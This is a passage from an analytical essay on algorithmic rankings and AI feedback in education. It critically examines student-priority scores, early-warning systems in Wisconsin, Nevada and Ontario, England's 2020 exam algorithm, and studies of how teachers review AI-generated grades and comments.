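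Some of those 123 may not have needed help. Single signals that flag more than half of a class are not very useful to an instructor with limited time, which is a reason to use a stricter score. But nobody checked which students were struggling, and small changes in the weights can change who is flagged. For example, moving 0.05 of weight from help-seeking to understanding would lower Case A's score to 0.490, and she would no longer be flagged.

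The score also depends heavily on the survey, which supplies the understanding and reflection risks. A student who doesn't answer it has no complete score, and one who wrongly believes she understands everything gets a low understanding risk.

A companion paper shows how few students may have complete data. In *Evaluating Learner Representations for Differentiation Prior to Instructional Outcomes*, Park, Medhat and colleagues (2026) studied 8,838 questions that 200 students in a graduate computer science course had asked an AI teaching assistant. Profiles built from a student's whole history distinguished students better than profiles built from the wording of their questions, but the results cover only the 39 students with complete histories. Park and colleagues also caution that differences between profiles may be noise and that the profiles only approximate a learner.

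### Do the rankings match other evidence?

Without grades, Park and colleagues had no final result to test the topic ranking against, so they compared it with what instructors and students had said. They used a rank correlation, which measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The ranking agreed well with the instructors' concerns. The correlation was 0.80 across the 19 topics with survey data, and three of the system's top five topics were among those that concerned instructors. This is encouraging, but it rests on five interviews, and the sources aren't independent. Before their interviews, the instructors had used the dashboard, which showed them unresolved questions to Jill Watson. R also comes from questions to Jill Watson, so some of the agreement may be due to this shared data.

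The correlation with students' self-reported difficulty was weaker, at 0.46. Park and colleagues call this an independent comparison, but self-reported difficulty is s, which enters the score P through D. For example, if three topics all have an R of 0.10 and s values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, their D values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. P then ranks them in the same order as s, and the correlation is 1. When s is below R, the effect reverses, so the overlap doesn't always inflate the correlation, but it does make 0.46 hard to interpret.

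R by itself doesn't contain s, so it allows a cleaner comparison. Its correlation with self-reported difficulty was 0.29, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only 19 topics. The topics also aren't fully independent, since the survey question had 13 items and some items must have supplied data for more than one topic.

For the overlooked students, the main result is an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.96. AUC is common in evaluations of medical tests. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen person with a disease gets a higher test value than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and always ranking the sick person higher gives an AUC of 1.

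Here the two groups were isolated learners and comparison students. The researchers scored each student higher if the system had given high priority to the topics she was exposed to in the weeks when she reported difficulty. An AUC of 0.96 means an isolated learner nearly always scored above a comparison student. Using R alone instead of the full priority score gave an AUC of 0.91.

But this test had only two isolated learners and 31 comparison students, which makes 62 possible pairs. An AUC of 0.96 means about 59.5 pairs were in the right order, counting a tie as half, and 0.91 means about 56.5. Combining signals therefore put about three more pairs in the right order, each involving one of the same two isolated learners. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the 0.96 runs from 0.89 to 1.00, which includes 0.91.

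A few cases can change an AUC substantially, even in a larger sample. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a doctor whose AUC for reading bowel scans rose from 0.84 to 0.96 when the researchers changed the confidence scores for two patients.

The result also depends on the system's own student score, which classified the two students as isolated. The test therefore shows that one part of the system tends to agree with another. Even a bigger sample couldn't show whether either student needed help. Somebody would have had to talk to them or look at their later work to find out.

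Park and colleagues also found that students who rated their understanding highly tended to be more confident in their abilities (correlation 0.43) and to score higher on part of the reflection questionnaire (correlation 0.37). Both correlations are between answers students gave in the same survey, so they are weak evidence about what the students had learned. The researchers describe all their findings as preliminary and exploratory, and note that they come from a single course.

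### The case for a visible formula

The system's greatest strength is that people can inspect how it ranks priorities, which the history teacher cannot do with her list. An instructor who wonders why analogical reasoning is at the top can open its decision record and see that most of the score comes from the share of struggling students. Park and colleagues have also released a version of the code that others can run.

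A simple formula may also work better than it appears to. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people are good at deciding which evidence matters and bad at combining it. One of his examples is admission to a graduate psychology programme at the University of Oregon. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college correlated at 0.48 with later faculty ratings. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated at 0.19, though this figure covered only 23 students. Dawes also recommended such formulas where nobody can measure the outcome, as when an instructor does not yet have grades. However, his evidence comes from cases where researchers could eventually check the predictions. He also assumed that whoever built the formula knew whether each measure should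 raise or lower the score, whereas the survey answers in Park and colleagues' formula can do either.

Park and colleagues also argue that the ranking hardly depends on the exact weights. When they tried weights of 0.60 for R, 0.40 for D and 0 for F, the same ten topics ranked highest. When they removed D, the top five stayed the same, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the original.

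This stability answers the objection that 0.70 should have been 0.60, since the instructor would see nearly the same topics either way. But some of the stability was guaranteed in advance. Changing the weight of F can't move any topic, and no change of weights can reorder the 35 topics without survey data among themselves, because they differ only in R. Pairs of those topics account for 595 of the 1,431 possible pairs, or 42%.

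Weighted sums also generally stay stable when the weights change. In Dawes's example, X and Y are unrelated measures, yet the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. A stable ranking should therefore be expected whether or not the signals are good. For example, if the software that labels students' questions consistently mislabeled those about planning, the ranking would be wrong under every set of weights.

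With D removed and F the same for every topic, the formula sorts topics by R alone. The researchers would therefore have got the same top five by counting struggling students and ignoring both the survey and the interviews. The ranking was stable partly because the other two signals made little difference to it.

The JRC and OECD recommend testing the choice of measures in the score, how the designers fill in missing data and how they combine the parts, as well as the weights. Removing D partly tests the choice of measures. Testing the missing-data rule would have been at least as useful, because in the history example a topic can move between first and third place without any change in the weights.

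The decision record could mislead an instructor, because a D of 0 may mean either that the students agreed perfectly with the evidence from their questions or that nobody asked them.

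## What harm can a ranking do when its workings are hidden?

The history teacher's list is opaque, unlike Park and colleagues' topic ranking. The people the list affects can't see its inputs, its weights or the gaps in its evidence.

Most of the evidence about harm from such rankings comes from early-warning systems, which use student records to predict who is likely to fail or drop out. A government survey cited in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) suggests that over half of US public schools had some kind of early-warning system by 2015.

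### How a ranking can harm students

No school record measures how much help a student needs, so designers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Early-warning systems usually use a student's chance of dropping out. But one student may leave because her family has run out of money, which tutoring won't fix, while another may need a tutor all year and still graduate.

A proxy can also hide struggling students across a whole group. McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, rebuilt the early-warning system of Centennial College in Ontario from the college's data and design documents. The system predicts whether new students will finish their programme on time, and treats dropping out, failing and transferring elsewhere as the same outcome. Among domestic students who didn't finish, the rebuilt model had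 predicted success for 61% of those aged 36 to 40, but only 20% of those aged 19 or 20. Older students finish more often on average, so the model probably learned to treat older age as a sign that a student would finish, and missed older students who were struggling.

When there is a cut-off, a small difference in score can decide whether a student gets help. Nevada, for example, pays schools extra for students who receive a low score from an automated system. The cut-off is 72, according to The Nevada Independent. At the rate for fiscal year 2025, a school would receive an extra $3,294 for a student scoring 72 and nothing extra for a student scoring 73.

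Cut-offs also hide large differences between students in the same group. Centennial's system puts the bottom 23% of students in a high-risk tier and the next 27% in a medium-risk tier. The medium tier covers predicted chances of success from about 0.4 to 0.8, and its predictions were much less reliable than those in the low-risk tier. McConvey and colleagues argue that staff read "medium risk" as a moderate need for help when it often means that the prediction is uncertain. Most of the gap between men and women was already in the predictions. McConvey and colleagues blame the tiers for amplifying differences between groups, but by their own figures the tiers widened this gap only from 36% to 40%.

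When time is short, helping the students at the top of a list leaves less time for everyone else. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, trained a similar model on records from an Ontario college. It predicted success for 56% of the international students who didn't finish, so advisers working from its list would never have contacted them. Such mistakes are hard to discover. If the history teacher meets a student who turns out to be fine, she learns that the list was wrong about him, but not whether it was wrong about the student in nineteenth place.

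Finally, a label can change how people treat a student, or how the student sees herself. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students in Wisconsin describe learning that their state had been colour-coding students by risk of dropping out. One of them, Maurice Newton, said the words "high risk" discourage students who are already struggling. His account shows that a label can hurt, but not how often it changes what a teacher does or whether a student graduates.

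### Where the opacity comes from

All four kinds of harm can happen even when anyone can read the formula. Opacity makes these harms harder to notice and challenge, and it has three main sources.

A ranking's workings are sometimes hidden because the vendor treats them as a trade secret and refuses to disclose them. A law or a purchasing contract could require disclosure. But *Fairness Theatre* points out that many colleges lack the expertise to write such terms or the bargaining power to get them, and that a right to audit is of little use if the vendor doesn't cooperate.

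A model's complexity can also hide its workings. Wisconsin's system combined methods such as random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. It used more than 40 pieces of information about each student, and the state trained a new model for every grade every year. Publishing all of this would let a statistician test the system, but a school counsellor still couldn't work out why one student scored lower than another.

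The third source is an interface that shows a rank without its reasons. The formula behind the history teacher's list might be as simple as Park and colleagues', but she sees only names in order. This is probably the easiest source to fix, since the vendor could show the main reasons beside each name. Her students still wouldn't know the list existed unless the school told them.

The three can occur together. The Ontario college in *Fairness Theatre* bought a platform that selects an algorithm automatically. The college's data scientists could add new data but couldn't adjust the algorithm, and advisers received only the resulting risk assessments.

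### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. The system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, mainly to help high-school counsellors decide which new students to look at first.

The department set a cut-off of 0.785 and allowed for an error of about 0.03 either way. Students whose whole range fell below the cut-off were labelled high risk, and those whose range lay entirely above it were labelled low risk. The rest were labelled moderate risk because, much as at Centennial, their scores were too close to the cut-off to place them on either side. Perdomo and colleagues checked the labels of about 215,000 students against what happened later.

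| Label | Predicted chance of graduating on time | Approximate share of students | Actually graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Above 0.815 | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 0.755 to 0.815 | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | Below 0.755 | 11% | Under 70% |

The Markup reported that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, while Perdomo and colleagues concluded that the system sorted students accurately. Both claims can be true. If "high risk" means that a student won't graduate on time, the label was wrong for more than two-thirds of the students who got it. But students labelled high risk also failed to graduate on time about three times as often as the average student in the state. A counsellor who saw only a red label might easily have assumed it meant that the student wouldn't graduate on time. The table also implies that more than a third of the students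 who didn't graduate on time had been labelled low risk.

The findings on race are harder to reconcile. The Markup reported more errors for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, but Perdomo and colleagues found that the predicted chances were closer to the truth for non-White students. Measures of accuracy can disagree when groups graduate at different rates. Perdomo and colleagues also found that, among students who in fact had an 80% chance of graduating on time, White students scored about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.60. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally at risk.

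To test whether the label mattered, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-off for high risk. These students are nearly identical apart from the label, so the label is probably the cause of any jump in graduation at the cut-off. They estimated that being labelled high risk rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The label may have helped or done nothing, and the result is evidence against a large average harm from stigma, at least for students near the cut-off.

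Publishing the formula would probably not have changed this much. The department had already released a technical paper on the system and a guide for schools. Telling students more would have let Newton and his classmate Mia Townsend object earlier to the use of race, which they learned about only when a reporter contacted them. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no set instructions for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

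Perdomo and colleagues think individual scores may have been unnecessary. Five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts, and information about schools and districts alone could target help about as well as the full system. They caution that this may not hold in less segregated places. In Wisconsin, though, the main problem seems to have been a lack of effective help in schools already known to be struggling.

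The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system and removed its scores from school dashboards on 12 October 2023, and told districts to keep using local data. As of August 2026, the department was still evaluating the system's future, according to its DEWS dashboards page.

### Nevada's at-risk score

Nevada uses a ranking of students to distribute school funding for those at risk. The state used to identify these students by their eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches. It now uses a "GRAD score", which a machine-learning system from Infinite Campus calculates from about 70 pieces of data on each student. The lowest-scoring fifth count as at risk, although those who also qualify for special education or as English learners bring their schools other funding instead.

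The change concentrated the money on far fewer students, as figures in the Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Definition History* show.

| Fiscal year | Measure | Students funded | Amount per student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Lunch eligibility | 247,286 | $243 | $60.3 million |
| 2024 | GRAD score | 63,325 | $3,137 | $198.7 million |

Under the new system, some schools no longer had any students classified as at-risk. David Fossett, the principal of a Henderson school with more than 250 low-income children, said the system had identified none of them as at-risk. "We still don't truly know how it works," he told a reporter in a story carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. In January 2025, the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reported similar concerns in the legislature.

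The state had considered a more transparent option. *At Risk Definition* (2020), a slide deck from the Nevada Department of Education, lists alternative criteria such as low test scores, foster care, family poverty and repeating a grade. It describes these criteria as easy to explain, but warns that using them would sharply reduce the number of eligible students and so might miss some who needed help. The GRAD score later cut the number of eligible students by almost three-quarters.

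Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) analysed the score for the state in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*. Students it flagged did worse on tests, with 70% at the lowest level in maths, compared with 32% of those it didn't flag. Because the unflagged group is about four times as large, it contained well over half of the lowest scorers in maths, though some of these students would have brought their schools other funding.

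The group also changes quickly. Of the students who brought at-risk funding in 2022/23, 27% lost that status the next year because of a change in the score. Under direct certification, which is based on families' participation in assistance programmes, 12% would have lost it. Washoe County's count fell by 36% in one year. A relative cut-off adds to the instability, because a student can leave the bottom fifth when other students' scores fall, even if her own stays the same.

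Tanner and colleagues assumed, without testing, that the score predicts graduation accurately. Nevada could test this without seeing the formula by comparing old scores with who later graduated, so secrecy is a poor excuse for not knowing how well the score works. Secrecy does more harm to someone like Fossett, who can't check whether his students' records contained an error or a gap.

Even so, publishing the formula wouldn't have added any money. If the state had divided the 2024 total among all 247,286 students who qualified in 2022, each would have received about $803. *Finally, A Review of At-Risk*, from the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, calls the 20% limit arbitrary because it stays the same however many students need support. The limit was always public, and a 2023 state law wrote it into the definition of "at risk". The score was still in use in October 2025.

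### England's 2020 exam grades

In England, the grading method was public by the time students received their grades, and it still caused an outcry. The government cancelled exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to predict each student's grade in each subject and to rank the students within each grade. For larger groups, its algorithm used the ranking but mostly ignored the predicted grades. It used the school's results from previous years, adjusted for the current students' earlier attainment, to calculate how many of each grade the school should get, then gave the best grades to the students ranked highest.

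If a school's past results implied no A* grades in physics, its best physics student could get an A at most, even if she was the strongest the school had ever taught. For very small groups, the algorithm instead used teachers' grades, which tended to be more generous. Small groups were more common in private schools.

When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages the same day. Four days later, the government dropped the algorithm and let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. In 2021 teachers decided the grades without an algorithm, and exams returned in 2022.

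Ofqual disclosed its model on results day, too late for a student whose university place depended on her grade. A parliamentary committee had asked it in July to publish the model immediately so that others could examine it. If Ofqual had done so, critics might have forced a change before anyone received a grade. But they would have found the fault in Ofqual's goal of keeping grades in line with earlier years. Without exam results, Ofqual could not identify a student who was better than her school's record.

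English councils also use scores to find teenagers at risk of leaving school without work, training or further education. Youth Futures Foundation's *Research into the use and effectiveness of Risk of NEET Indicators (RONIs)* (2026) describes seven councils' tools. Several councils had changed their criteria, for instance by giving less weight to free school meals. Even the most advanced tools depended on schools to add what they knew about a student's circumstances. None of the seven councils had formally evaluated whether its tool improved students' outcomes. Official guidance from July 2026, *Using a risk of NEET indicator (RONI) approach*, nevertheless asks education providers to consider developing or contributing to such tools. Criteria are easier to correct when schools can discuss them, but discussion can't show whether a tool works.

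### Fixing a ranking from the outside

A college that can't change a vendor's model can still adjust its scores. *Fairness Theatre* tested six ways of doing this to make predictions fairer between groups. The model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students. One method treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, so it changed 706 predictions, all for international students and mostly towards success. Among international students who didn't finish, the share predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, which would have hidden more struggling students from their advisers.

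McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve dashboard figures while students still face the errors, or face more of them. They attribute it largely to contracts that deny colleges access to the model. Their evidence only partly supports this, because the college could have seen from the model's output that international students already had the better predictions, without knowing anything about the formula.

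Another method equalised the groups by flagging about half of all students. McConvey and colleagues calculate that at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would then have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Full access to the model wouldn't reduce that number unless the college accepted a less equal result.

An explanation can also make a bad ranking more acceptable. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on language models in education, describes an experiment in which students received random predictions that they would pass or fail, which they believed came from an AI system. Students were more likely to consider the outcome fair when they understood how the system had supposedly produced it. Schools should therefore be wary of treating students' satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that a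 ranking is sound.

### Are human lists any better?

Defenders of these systems can reply that a teacher's priorities are hidden too. Without the tool, the history teacher would still have half an hour and 28 students. She might choose those who asked for help, or those she happened to remember, and she couldn't say how much weight she had given each factor.

A teacher's choices could also be unfair. In *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025), a study of school English classes with an AI writing assistant, active students kept asking the teacher questions and got more of her attention without any ranking, while others turned to the AI. In Wisconsin, Townsend's counsellor wouldn't recommend her for advanced classes because her grades had been fluctuating. She enrolled in two anyway, encouraged by Newton and her parents, and said she was enjoying them.

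England's teachers were not a neutral alternative either. They had produced the rankings that the algorithm used, and students couldn't see the reasons behind them. Once the teachers' grades counted, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25% the year before to about 38%.

An automated ranking has the advantage that its scores can be stored and checked. Perdomo and colleagues could test a decade of Wisconsin's predictions, and nobody could do the same for a decade of counsellors' hunches. But an error in a statewide score affects every school, while a teacher's blind spot affects her own classes. A student can also ask her teacher for a reason and perhaps persuade the teacher to reconsider.

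The fairest comparison is between schools that have an early-warning system and similar schools that rely on their usual methods. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of this kind with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions or low grades. Education Week (2024) reports a Harvard study of one large district in which a system improved attendance, but not for low-income students. The benefits were small, though these results don't suggest that schools did better without the systems.

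## Do teachers correct AI feedback, and do students gain when they do?

Schools that use AI feedback usually count on a teacher to catch its mistakes, but two opposite habits can get in the way. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject correct output because a machine produced it.

Suppose the essay tool generates a comment that a student never mentions reparations, but the history teacher can see a paragraph about them on the second page. Passing the comment on anyway would be automation bias, while deleting a correct comment about a wrong date because she doesn't trust software would be algorithm aversion. But if the tool generates advice to write more for a student who is ill, and the tool has no record of the illness and the teacher doesn't know about it, passing the advice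 on is not automation bias, because she had no evidence against it.

How often teachers accept AI feedback can't show whether they are biased or judging well unless we also know how often the feedback was wrong. Most studies of real classrooms don't measure this. An experiment can avoid the problem by planting errors in the feedback.

### A wrong score of 5 out of 10

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score. Each teacher saw one exercise from their own subject, always scored 5 out of 10. A list beside it marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so anyone could work out the fair score.

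For about half of the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. Each teacher then entered the score they thought the work deserved.

The outcome is the distance between that score and the fair one:

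Gap = |teacher's score − fair score|

In the harsh case, a teacher who keeps the 5 leaves a gap of 3, and one who raises it to 7 leaves a gap of 1. The table shows the average gaps.

| Planted error | Gap when labelled human | Gap when labelled AI | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair score 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.200 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
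| Too generous (fair score 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Goulas and colleagues' main result is that the AI label made the gap 22% larger when the score was too harsh. This figure is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by the average gap of 1.384 under the human label. The raw difference between the two averages is only 0.200, or 14%. The adjusted estimate accounts for factors such as a teacher's subject, county, age and experience, and how generously they had marked a practice exercise. Because the labels were assigned at random, both figures estimate the same effect, and the adjusted one is probably more precise. By either estimate, the AI label lowered the student's mark by between 0.2 and 0.3 out of 10.

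When the score was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. The interval for that result includes 0.300, so the result alone can't rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh case. But a joint analysis of both cases found that the label's effect depended on whether the score was too generous or too harsh.

The largest numbers in the table have little to do with AI. Teachers who believed that a colleague had given the harsh score gave marks about 1.4 away from the fair score, even with the list of right and wrong answers in front of them. Teachers were even further off when the suggested score was generous, whoever they thought had given it. Every teacher saw a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of this error came from the suggestion. Some teachers may be reluctant to give anyone 2 out of 10.

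The direction of an error matters because AI graders often score too generously. The one AlGhamdi tested did so even though its totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the instructor's. AlGhamdi cites two other studies with the same pattern, one of ChatGPT 3.5 and one of GPT-5 on calculus answers. If most errors are generous, teachers will less often see the harsh errors that they are slower to correct when a grade is labeled as AI-generated. A generous error still matters when a student needs help and the inflated score hides it.

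### Why did the AI label matter?

After entering a score, the teachers rated its source on intentions, ability, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step, here a rating, and the part that doesn't. In the harsh case, ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300, or 73%, and responsibility for 0.143, or 48%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers calculated each separately and the ratings overlap. They interpret the results to mean that strictness makes an AI grader look competent, so teachers leave more of its harsh score in place.

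The teachers gave their ratings after grading, so a teacher who had stayed close to the 5 might have rated its source as capable to justify her own decision. Goulas and colleagues therefore call the analysis suggestive.

The second problem is that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both cases, though the difference was smaller in the harsh case. The part of the label's effect that passes through the ability rating is the label's effect on the rating multiplied by the rating's link with the gap. If the AI label lowered the rating, this product can be positive only if teachers who rated the source as more able left smaller gaps, which is the reverse of the proposed explanation. The statistical adjustments might account for this, but the experiment is much better evidence that the label mattered than of why it did.

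The effect in the harsh case was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the intervals overlap, and an effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. If the differences are real, they would be worrying, because the teachers most likely to adopt AI could be the worst at checking it.

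Scepticism about AI didn't protect these teachers as a group. Their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. About three-quarters of those who wrote reservations mentioned ethical concerns, mainly that AI can't take account of a student's circumstances, such as an illness or a difficult home. The experiment didn't test whether teachers would correct for such circumstances, because everything they needed was on the page. In real marking, teachers have no checklist and often work late in the evening. Goulas and colleagues think these conditions could make teachers rely more on AI or judge more independently.

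### How often do teachers change the AI's drafts?

In ordinary use, nobody plants errors in AI feedback for teachers to catch, so researchers often measure how much of it teachers change. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, analysed 1,349 AI-drafted comments that 117 teachers reviewed on a platform called Tutoria. Each comment responded to a student's answer to a short open question, on subjects such as the periodic table and algorithms, and the teacher could accept, edit or rewrite it. Teachers sent 1,050 of the comments (77.8%) unchanged.

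When teachers left a comment unchanged, they may have agreed with it rather than deferred to the model. Before the model wrote a comment, the teacher marked the answer, or passages in it, as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the model used those marks. A teacher who had marked an answer as incorrect may have seen no reason to change a comment that explained the mistake.

The study also didn't assess which drafts contained errors. At the 7% error rate that Herklotz and colleagues found for GPT-4, about 94 of the 1,349 drafts would have contained errors. The teachers changed 299 drafts, so they could have corrected all 94 or none. The error rate on Tutoria may have been quite different. Still, if most drafts were right, even a perfect reviewer would have left most of them unchanged.

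Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of their drafts, while the most active tenth edited about two-thirds of theirs. Some of this variation is probably chance, because teachers reviewed only 11.5 drafts on average, and a few who reviewed far more raised that average.

Not every edit was a correction. Teachers' edits shortened drafts from an average of 48 words to 41, and often replaced an explanation with a brief statement of what was right or wrong. This could help a student who skips long comments but hurt one who needs the explanation. Borchers and colleagues also trained models to predict from a draft's text whether the teacher would edit it. The best model had an AUC of 0.75, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.77. A tool could use such predictions to point teachers to drafts they are likely to edit, but these are not necessarily the drafts that are wrong.

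Instructors changed far more in a laboratory study of CoGrader, a system for grading project reports (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Four university teachers and eight doctoral students with teaching experience used it to grade five reports from a master's course in data visualisation. They changed about 64% of the AI's scores and comments on certain criteria.

Before the AI graded anything, each participant sorted the criteria into those where they were willing to rely on the AI's score, such as grammar, and those where they would use it only as a reference, such as creativity. The 64% applies only to the reference criteria. For the criteria they left to the AI, nine of the 12 participants said they checked most of the facts it cited against the reports. The other three checked only the criteria they considered important.

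The difference from Tutoria is therefore partly due to the task, since people disagree more about creativity than about the periodic table. CoGrader's participants also had 50 minutes to explore the system and grade only five reports, while a teacher with a full class has much less time for each piece of work. CoGrader's design may have contributed too, because the AI's comments had to quote passages from the report as evidence, and participants had already decided where their own judgement was needed.

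It is unclear whether all this editing made the grades better or worse. The participants' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the reports' original grades, but Chen and colleagues don't give the correlation for the AI's unedited scores.

Sometimes teachers distrust AI for good reason. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 of the teachers in the Colleague AI pilot in Washington State. Many liked the AI's comments as a first draft but didn't trust its scores. On one teacher's 10-point assessment, the AI marked some students out of 10 and others out of 20. Teachers who stop relying on such scores are responding to errors they have seen, not showing algorithm aversion. The AI still graded 92.2% of submitted work in the median case, but students could start the grading themselves, so this figure reflects use of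 the feature more than teachers' acceptance of its results.

### The FeedbackWriter trial

Unlike these studies, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* followed what students did with the feedback. It reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The students wrote two essays, each with a first draft, feedback and a revised draft, and the assistants assessed 1,366 drafts. For the first essay, a random group of assistants used FeedbackWriter and the rest used a version without AI. The groups swapped for the second essay. Both had the same marking scheme and the same collection of comments from earlier semesters.

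FeedbackWriter breaks the task into steps that an assistant can check. For each item in the marking scheme, a language model (GPT-4o) highlights the relevant sentences in the essay, judges whether the student has met the item and drafts a comment. If something is missing, the comment is usually a question that hints at the gap without giving the answer. A comment that the instructor has used before appears next to the draft.

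The boxes for the final comment and the score start empty, whereas Tutoria's teachers started from a finished draft. The teaching assistant has to insert a suggestion or write something herself, so students receive only the AI comments she has chosen. The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed 11.3%. About half of their comments began as AI suggestions, and many of the others came from the instructor's collection.

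Students revised better when their assistant had FeedbackWriter. Their final drafts scored an estimated 5 percentage points higher, or roughly two more items on the marking scheme. The paper reports this as an effect of 0.50 standard deviations and compares it to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. This seems generous, because final drafts had a standard deviation of 17 points, which makes 5 points only about 0.3 standard deviations. The 0.50 is presumably relative to the smaller spread that remains after adjusting for the first draft, the assignment and differences between students and between assistants.

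GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that produced the suggestions. The researchers used its scores instead of the assistants' own grades because the assistants differed too much in how strictly they marked. A human expert checked 60 essays, and the model's judgements matched 84.6% of the expert's 2,100. This makes the scores credible in general, but a student who follows the model's hints may end up writing what the model scores highly, and some of the gain could come from that.

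Students didn't do better with FeedbackWriter on the post-test, an optional quiz on the same concepts the day after the revised essay was due. After adjustment, the difference was −0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The raw averages were 59% with FeedbackWriter and 56% without it, but more of the results without it came from the second quiz, where scores were about 35 points lower than on the first. That imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 3 points.

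The adjustment is also flawed because it holds the quality of the revised draft constant, although improving that draft was what FeedbackWriter did. It therefore leaves out anything students learned by revising better. This probably makes little difference, since in the same analysis a draft that was 5 points better went with a quiz score only about half a point higher. The researchers think a single revision gives students too little practice with each concept for the quiz to show an effect. The trial is therefore good evidence that the feedback improved the essays, but no evidence that students learned more economics.

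Students' revised drafts also scored higher when assistants used more of the AI's critical comments, by about half a percentage point per additional comment. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because access to FeedbackWriter was randomly assigned to assistants but the number of suggestions they used was not. An assistant can insert a critical suggestion only where the model, or her correction of it, marks something as missing, so essays with many such comments tended to have more gaps that a student could easily fill. Adjusting for the first draft's score removes some of this problem, but probably not all. A conscientious assistant might also use more suggestions and write better comments of her own.

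Even if the link is causal, it concerns assistants who adopted the AI's suggestions, not those who corrected them. The trial compared people with and without AI suggestions. It didn't include students who received the AI's comments directly, so it can't show whether the 2,747 judgements that assistants reversed affected anyone's essay.

### Trials with and without human review

Other recent trials have the same gap. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a team from Google and the learning platform Eedi tested the AI tutor LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a student in the tutoring group got a maths question wrong, the platform randomly connected them to either a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor reviewed every LearnLM message before the student saw it. Students outside the tutoring group got a written hint instead.

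Students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a session with the supervised AI, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor, and 56.2% after a written hint. The AI's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so it might not be real. There is much clearer evidence for its 10-point advantage over written hints.

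The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unedited. Few of their edits corrected factual errors. The most common reason for editing, at 44.3% of edits, was pacing, because LearnLM tended to keep asking probing questions after a student had understood the point and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, for example to greet a student whom the tutor had already helped twice. LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, so the tutors supplied from memory what it had left out.

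The paper also reports only five factual errors in the 3,617 messages, or 0.1%. The tutors found them by rechecking the messages they had edited or rewritten. Any error the tutors had missed would have been among the 2,691 messages sent unedited, which they didn't recheck. The true rate may well be low, but this method couldn't detect automation bias.

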